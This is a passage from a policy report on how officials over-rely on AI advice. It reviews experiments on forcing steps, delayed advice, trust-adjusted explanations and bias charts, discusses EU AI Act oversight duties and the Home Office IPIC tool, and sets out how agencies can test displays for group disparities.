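The forcing steps more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but people also used correct advice less. Correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people with no AI. For the whole decision, including the substitute, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

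Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three steps and mostly report them together, so their result is not specific to deciding first. Spillner and colleagues tested that step separately in an experiment on predicting which students were at risk of dropping out. In it, 152 people saw the AI's prediction immediately and 146 had to make their own first. Deciding first increased the odds of accepting wrong advice by 58% (p = .001), which would, for example, raise acceptance from 45% to 56%. Overall agreement with the AI rose only slightly, which suggests that acceptance of right advice hardly changed.

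Spillner and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's advice. Everyone judged the same 15 students, and the AI was wrong about only four of them, so something peculiar to those four cases could have contributed to the result. Even so, this study is the more direct test of deciding before seeing the AI's advice, and it gives an agency little reason to expect that the step will reduce over-reliance.

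Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may affect trained people differently. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and others in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often if they had made their own diagnosis first. They could have caught more errors or rejected more good advice. In the experiments on skin diagnosis, the order made almost no difference to final accuracy. In Douglas County, where child protection teams decided before looking at the risk score, the score seldom changed their minds. Deciding first may therefore protect experienced officers from bad advice mainly by reducing the influence of all advice.

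Another way to make people think is to show them only part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies of this approach, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check a complete answer fairly easily in both tasks, so withholding part of the explanation may have removed useful information.

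### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

People can't blindly follow advice they don't see. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea at LMU Munich in three online experiments with about 80 people each. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border guard might, with help from an AI system that was right in 92.5% of cases.

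In the first experiment, participants who could request the advice did so for only 27% of the pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the advice was always visible. They did slightly worse on pairs the AI had judged correctly, because they often went without useful advice. They seemed to do better on pairs it had judged wrongly, but this difference was not significant on its own.

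Participants followed the AI's advice more often when they requested it than when it appeared automatically. In the second experiment, participants always saw the AI's verdict and could request a figure for how similar the faces were. Those who requested the figure followed the verdict less often. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for advice when they are undecided and for a similarity figure when they doubt the verdict.

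People agreed with the AI less when they asked for a similarity figure, but this does not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that figures on request reduced over-reliance. People chose when to ask, so their doubts could explain the lower agreement even if the figure had no effect. A comparison of the two displays across all pairs found no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong.

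In the third experiment, participants decided first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. The table shows how often they were wrong.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any advice | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Final answer, advice only after a disagreement | 4.3% | 37.6% |
| Final answer, advice visible from the start | 6.0% | 28.3% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. In the third experiment, however, when advice appeared only after a disagreement, people rejected correct advice less often and their final answers matched more of the AI's errors.

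Much of this follows from the procedure. With two possible answers, either the person or the AI must be right when they disagree. If the AI is wrong, its advice therefore appears only to people who have already answered correctly, so it can only do harm. People who make the same mistake as the AI get no warning, and can infer from the absence of a message that the AI agrees with them.

On these figures, if the AI is right more than about 85% of the time, showing its advice only after a disagreement leads to fewer errors than always showing it. Many tools in public services are less accurate, including the Swedish employment tool at 68%. The 85% threshold is rough, because each participant saw only three wrong verdicts with each procedure and the difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

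### Reasons that depend on how much the person trusts the AI

Most displays give the same explanations to people who distrust the system and people who believe everything it suggests. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adjusted the explanations to each user's level of trust. Each participant solved 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

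Some participants were doctors diagnosing invented patients. When they disagreed with the AI, they gave in to 26% of its misdiagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed participants an argument for the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when their trust was above 8. The AI was simulated in most of their experiments. In the last one, 60 lay people answered science questions with advice from the language model Llama 3.1, and half of them received reasons matched to their trust. The figures cover only questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

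| | No adjustment | Adjusted reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is one of the few remedies that reduced one kind of error without increasing the other as much. The doctors showed a similar pattern, but there were only 20 of them in each condition. Always showing the supporting argument made the doctors less accurate, as one would expect if fluent reasons also make wrong advice more convincing.

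Part of the benefit could come from slowing people down, because participants had to wait 15 seconds after receiving a supporting argument before they could answer. In a separate experiment, a ten-second pause without any argument reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help, so the arguments probably did some of the work there. (The message was also untrue, since the system was not doing any extra reasoning.)

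Another weakness of the comparison is that a convincing argument can raise a person's trust above the cut-off, which removes their later answers from the low-trust figures. The people left in those figures may then differ between the two conditions, even though the researchers assigned the conditions at random.

A job centre would find this remedy hard to copy, because participants in the study learned the right answer within seconds and reported their trust 30 times. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the answers alone, but their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust that new participants reported. High trust may also be justified. If the system is much better than the officer, giving the officer reasons for doubt could lead them to reject good advice.

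### Showing people that the AI is biased

The remedies described so far address errors in general, but Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a display intended to make decisions fairer. They asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or refuse parole to candidates whose profiles were based on real American criminal records. Half the participants were Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to Black and white, male and female candidates, so a participant who judged only the record would have treated the groups alike.

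Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's bias. The order of the three conditions varied. On the chart, a dotted line showed how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group, and bars showed how much each fact contributed. A random number generator produced the figures, half indicating high bias and half low. The recommendations were also artificial and right half the time for every group, so neither the advice nor the chart could help anyone identify reoffenders.

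For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, regardless of which group had the higher accuracy. They conclude that the bias charts made decisions significantly fairer than those made without AI.

The last row of the table shows the average gap that chance alone would produce if participants had no bias and were right 60% of the time, roughly their actual accuracy.

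| Average gap in accuracy, in percentage points | No AI (8 cases) | AI alone (16 cases) | AI and bias chart (32 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected from chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The reported improvement is therefore about as large as we would expect if the chart had no effect. With only four Black and four white candidates, an unbiased participant who judges three of one group and two of the other correctly has a gap of 25 points by chance. With 16 candidates from each group, these chance gaps tend to be smaller. The gap between men and women also shrank as much as the racial gap, although the chart showed only ethnic bias. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of cases, but this simple calculation gives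 an effect as large as the one they report.

The small number of cases may also explain another apparent benefit. Averaged across participants, the share of candidates refused parole who had reoffended rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. But half of all candidates had reoffended, and participants judged 60% of all candidates correctly, so more than half of all refusals without AI must have been justified. The 45% average is probably so low because some participants refused only one or two of their eight candidates, or none.

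People agreed with 58.9% of recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it (p = .305). The margin of error for this difference runs from a fall of about seven points to a rise of two, so a large overall drop in reliance is unlikely. However, the comparison combines charts that indicated high bias with charts that indicated low bias, and participants may have rejected more advice after seeing the first kind and accepted more after the second. The chart also lowered the system's average usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

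Forty-eight people could have been enough to detect a large effect, since each took part in all three conditions. The problem is that the conditions had unequal numbers of cases. A repeat with 32 cases in each condition and a record of which group each participant favoured would be a much better test.

### Telling people where the AI fails

A display can state how accurate the AI is for the kind of case on the screen, instead of giving a general warning about bias. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online participants. Each had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite photographs or identify birds. In each task, one group worked alone, one saw answers from a simulated AI system, and one saw both the answers and a warning on certain cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

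The AI was right on 95% of ordinary cases, but on only 40% of one weak type and 20% of another. The weak types included very short reviews and two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw the AI's answers with warnings were more accurate than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite photographs, where unaided accuracy was already about 90%. In all three tasks, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who saw the AI's answers without warnings.

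The clearest benefit came from showing a warning with the AI's answers about two woodpecker species. People could tell the species apart without AI, did worse when they saw its answers, and did well again when the answers came with a warning. In this case, the warning gave them a reason to use what they already knew.

Warnings did not help people judge the types of review on which the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to override it. Each review was either genuine or fake, and the AI was right about only 20% of these types, so always choosing the opposite of its answer would have been right 80% of the time. Participants may not have thought of this, or they may have been reluctant to treat the AI's answer as evidence for the opposite one.

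The experiment may overstate the value of such warnings, because everyone who saw the AI's answers was told it was 90% accurate when it was right 73% of the time. The warnings may have helped partly by correcting that claim. Cabrera and colleagues do not report how often warnings led people to reject correct advice about the weak types.

The AI's weak areas were particular kinds of reviews, landscapes and birds, not groups of people. A similar note could have warned caseworkers that the Swedish tool was right for only 56% of young jobseekers. It would have helped only if caseworkers could tell which recommendations to doubt, because overriding every recommendation for this group would have rejected more right advice than wrong. The woodpecker result suggests that such warnings could help groups whose cases officers can judge well without AI. If officers and the system both often misjudge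 a group's cases, the warning would be correct but might not improve any decisions.

### Which people benefit

A remedy may help some officers more than others. Buçinca and colleagues compared participants who scored above the middle on need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, with those who scored below it. The table shows how each group did when the AI was wrong, both with advice shown at once and with a forcing step.

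| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice on the main source of carbohydrate | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Found the right source | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Got the whole decision right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing steps could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and those who enjoy it less, because only the first group showed a significant reduction in over-reliance and a significant improvement in whole decisions. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Over-reliance fell by 20 points among those who enjoy thinking and by 13 among the others, and the four rates behind those drops each have a standard error of five or six points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups improved almost equally at finding the right source.

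Other evidence on need for cognition is mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also reports that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from explanations. Cau and Spano's small set of loan and recruitment decisions suggested the reverse.

The people who enjoy thinking also trusted and liked the system less when it included a forcing step, while the others rated it about the same either way. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, from Communications of the ACM, the researcher Riva predicts that professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may tolerate such steps better than consumers do. Police officers and caseworkers might too, though a 30-second wait takes more patience after dozens of cases in a day than in a short experiment.

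Gender could matter as well. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 147 men and 89 women online to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI system. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one of three kinds. The most successful kind gave ranges of values for features such as garden size that would have led the AI to predict a lower price. It reduced people's errors compared with no explanation and made them more willing to let the AI decide, provided they could see all the facts about the house.

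Men made larger errors than women and chose the AI's estimate over their own less often. Röber and colleagues interpret the larger errors as a sign that men understood the AI less well. But participants could see the AI's prediction in the first part of the experiment, so men may have made larger errors there because they ignored better advice. The difference between men and women remained after accounting for education, age and experience with AI.

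Röber and colleagues did not design the experiment to study gender and do not know the cause. They did not measure self-confidence or anxiety about AI, which could be involved. Earlier research found that women were more anxious about AI and viewed it less favourably, which would suggest the opposite result. The finding is also about how men and women did on average, not whether an explanation helped one gender more, so it is not evidence that any of these displays would widen a gap between male and female officers.

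Differences between officers affect the public most when different groups see different officers. Suppose a new procedure raises the share of AI errors that half the officers correct from 30% to 50%, but doesn't change what the other half do. If an agency assigns cases at random, officers will correct 40% of the errors about every group. If the officers who improved handle three quarters of group A's cases but only a quarter of group B's, the agency will correct 45% of the errors about group A and 35% of those about group B. In Sweden, where jobseekers who needed a translator went to local offices, a procedure that worked better for the central staff would have left those jobseekers less protected from the tool's mistakes than the jobseekers the central staff handled.

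## What must an agency show its officers, and how can it test the effect on each group?

No display has worked well enough across different tasks for an agency to adopt it without first testing it on its own officers. The EU's AI Act covers what an agency must know about a high-risk AI system and who must oversee it, but it largely lets the developer and the agency decide what the officer sees on screen. Most of the relevant rules do not apply until December 2027.

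### What the AI Act requires

Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk uses, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits and several tasks in policing and migration.

Article 13, in the European Commission's current text, requires the developer to give the agency instructions that state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. The instructions must also cover the system's training data and its performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". An employment service could have a document showing that its tool is much less accurate for young people, while its caseworkers never see the figures, as happened in Sweden.

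Article 14 partly closes that gap by requiring the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the system and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them.

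Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can ask the agency for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can create exceptions.

None of these four articles requires the officer's screen to show a confidence figure or a written reason, or requires a test of whether officers decide better with the system than without it.

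The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026.

| Duty | Start date for Annex III uses |
|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 |
| Explain decisions to affected people (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Inform the agency, enable oversight, appoint overseers (Articles 13, 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
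| The same three articles, for public authorities' older systems whose design has not changed significantly | 2 August 2030 |

In December 2026, the AI literacy duty is therefore the only one of these duties that clearly binds an agency. The Omnibus also weakened it, so agencies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

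Article 86's start date is less clear. An online copy of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But its right to an explanation covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system", and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that nobody can use the right before then. It could also argue that its older systems are exempt until 2030, because the exemption for them is worded to cover nearly the whole Act. A claimant could answer that lawmakers postponed other provisions by name but not this one. An agency that starts preparing explanations now avoids depending on how a court interprets these provisions.

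### What the law assumes about human oversight

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, give three reasons to expect human oversight to make decisions fairer: a person may correct the system's errors and biases, can be held to account, and can consider individual circumstances. They conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims, and note that overseers may rely too much on the system or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it.

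The Act addresses over-reliance mainly by raising awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre experiment followed a discriminatory model as readily as a fair one despite an explicit warning.

The right to an explanation also depends on what the officer can explain. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that a clinician who has already deferred to an AI system may present its conclusion as an independent assessment. Officers may not know how much the system influenced them. Few of the data analysts who worked with an AI agent mentioned it when justifying their choices, so an officer could sincerely give a wrong account of "the role of the AI system".

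Ankolekar also describes a paradox in an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Its safeguards cover decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a human reviewer can weaken a person's claim to an explanation, even if the reviewer accepts every output.

### The Home Office and the cost of saying no

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest the next action in an immigration case. According to the Home Office's account, which appears in a document from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the tool applies "business rules" and is not trained. A member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation, and there are no targets for either. With fixed rules, the screen should be able to give a faithful rationale just by naming the rule that applied.

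Some reports say that officials have to give a reason only when they reject a recommendation. The Home Office's account does not settle this, because officials could be free to reject recommendations, with no targets to meet, and still have to explain each rejection in writing. The tool's caseworker manual would be better evidence. A redacted copy accompanies *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which the campaign group Privacy International made in August 2025.

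Rules of this kind do exist elsewhere, since the Swedish employment service and Allegheny County both required a written reason for some overrides.

A simple model shows how such a rule tilts reliance. Suppose that wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a recommendation do the same harm, *L*, and that writing a reason takes effort worth *e*. An official who thinks the recommendation has a probability *p* of being wrong will reject it only if

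*p* > 1/2 + *e*/(2*L*)

If rejecting took no extra effort, the official would do so whenever *p* was above 50%. If the effort is worth a fifth of the harm, the threshold rises to 60%. The rule therefore changes decisions only about recommendations that the official believes are 50–60% likely to be wrong. When officials judge these chances well, most of the extra recommendations they accept are wrong. The rule can still improve decisions if officials are overconfident and reject too much good advice.

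A rule that leads officials to accept more wrong recommendations can also widen the gap between groups. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations about group A are wrong, and 30 of every 100 about group B. If the rule raises acceptance of wrong recommendations from 50% to 60% for both groups, officials accept one more error per 100 recommendations about group A and three more per 100 about group B.

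Requiring reasons only for rejections also distorts the agency's records. Managers can read why officials rejected advice, but not why they accepted advice that was wrong. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including acceptances, would remove both problems. The reasons for accepting might not be very informative, though, since the analysts mostly repeated their agent's arguments.

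### A test that would be sufficient

An agency needs to compare officers working alone, the AI working alone, and officers using each display it is considering. It needs the officers' unaided decisions to tell whether the advice created a gap or the gap was already there, and the AI's own results to tell whether officers add anything. The AI-only test needs no participants, because the agency can run the system on the same files.

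The files should be real closed cases with known answers, or realistic copies of them. Each file should appear in every condition, because otherwise a display could look better just because it came with easier cases. No officer should see the same file twice. Every condition also needs the same number of cases from each group, since small numbers of cases inflate the average gap, as seems to have happened in the experiment with bias charts.

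The participants should be officers who do the job, working at their usual pace and under the usual rules for overriding advice. If they seldom learn how their cases turn out, the agency should not tell them the outcome after each decision in the test.

The agency should then split the results by group and by whether the AI was right. In the invented results below, the AI is right in 80% of cases for both groups.

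| | Group A, old → new display | Group B, old → new display |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions when the AI is right | 90% → 94% | 88% → 94% |
| Right decisions when the AI is wrong | 50% → 48% | 45% → 25% |
| Right decisions overall | 82% → 84.8% | 79.4% → 80.2% |

Overall accuracy rises for both groups, and the gap between them grows by only two percentage points. But officers catch a quarter of the AI's errors about group B, down from almost half.

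Only a fifth of these decisions show how officers handle wrong advice. The agency could include more wrong recommendations in the test and then use the AI's real accuracy in the formula for final accuracy. But if the AI is wrong unusually often, officers may trust it less than they would at work.

To split results by group, an agency needs records of who belongs to which group. The Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows agencies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The agency must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias and may not pass them on. The article does not oblige agencies to look for bias in this way.

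### How many decisions the test needs

Comparing the accuracy gap between two groups under two displays involves four cells, one for each combination of group and display. If accuracy is near 50% and each cell contains *n* independent decisions, the variance of each cell's accuracy is about 0.25/*n*. These four variances add, so the change in the gap has a variance of about 1/*n* and a standard error of about 1/√*n*.

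For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, the change must be about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a change of five percentage points therefore requires

*n* = (2.8/0.05)² ≈ 3,100

decisions in each cell, or about 12,500 in all. Finding a five-point difference in overall accuracy between two displays takes only about 3,100 in all. An experiment large enough to show which display is better on average can thus be far too small to show what it does to a gap.

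An experiment with 2,000 decisions spread evenly over the four cells can reliably detect a change in the gap only if the change is at least about 12.5 points. Many studies are no larger. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, 153 primary care doctors judged about 1,800 images, and the result was compatible with anything from a clear narrowing of the gap between skin tones to a clear widening.

The total also depends on the balance between groups. If group B supplied only 10% of the cases, as it might in an agency's ordinary workload, the test would need about 35,000 decisions. An agency may also want to know whether a display changes the gap between the groups in how often officers catch the AI's errors. Detecting a five-point change in that gap would take about 12,500 decisions in which the AI's advice was wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the test would need more than 60,000 decisions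 to include that many errors, unless the agency adds wrong recommendations.

These figures treat every decision as independent, but an officer who is good at one case is probably good at the next. If each officer uses only one display, the number needed to compare two displays grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of decisions per officer and *ρ* is the correlation between two decisions by the same officer. With 40 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95, and the 3,100 decisions become about 9,300, made by some 230 officers. Much of this increase disappears if every officer uses both displays in a random order, because an officer's general skill then affects both results equally. Having officers answer before and after seeing the advice, as Groh and colleagues did, also reduces the noise, but committing to an answer first may change how people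 use the advice.

Adding officers to a test cannot make up for having too few cases. If 600 officers judge the same 20 cases, the agency learns a lot about those 20 but little about future cases. Small agencies could run the same test separately and combine their totals without sharing anyone's sensitive data.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Some decisions have no agreed answer, such as which of two suitable courses a jobseeker should take. An agency could ask several experienced officers to judge each file independently, with more time and without the AI, and test only with the cases where they agree. But this leaves out the hardest cases, and these officers may share the prejudices the test is meant to find.

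The agency can use two other methods without knowing the correct decision in each case. It can plant a factual error in the advice, such as another person's address, and record how often officers notice it for each group. It can also give different officers the same file with only the name changed. If they accept the same advice more often for one name than the other, they are treating the groups differently. The agency can then compare this difference with the difference in decisions among officers who see no advice, to see whether the AI contributed to it.

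### When outcomes are visible only for some people

Past decisions are also an unreliable test of accuracy because an agency often sees the outcome only for the people it acted on. Suppose 10% of benefit claims are fraudulent in both groups, and officers randomly pick 200 claims from group A and 400 from group B to investigate. They will find about 20 frauds in group A and 40 in group B. The records will then show twice as many frauds in group B, and a system that reproduces this pattern will look accurate.

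Checking a random sample of the uninvestigated claims would reveal the difference. If the agency checked 100 of the 800 uninvestigated claims in group A and found ten frauds, it could estimate that it had missed about 80. But random checks burden honest claimants, and an agency cannot ethically skip investigations at random when children seem to be in danger.

The agency can still randomly assign the display in real cases and compare what happens to people afterwards. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which existed whether or not the agency had investigated a family. Such a trial can show whether a display improved average outcomes for each group, but not which individual decisions were wrong. The agency also has to keep its records long enough to check the predictions. Article 26 sets a minimum of six months for a system's logs, but a prediction that someone will be unemployed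 for a year takes a year to check.
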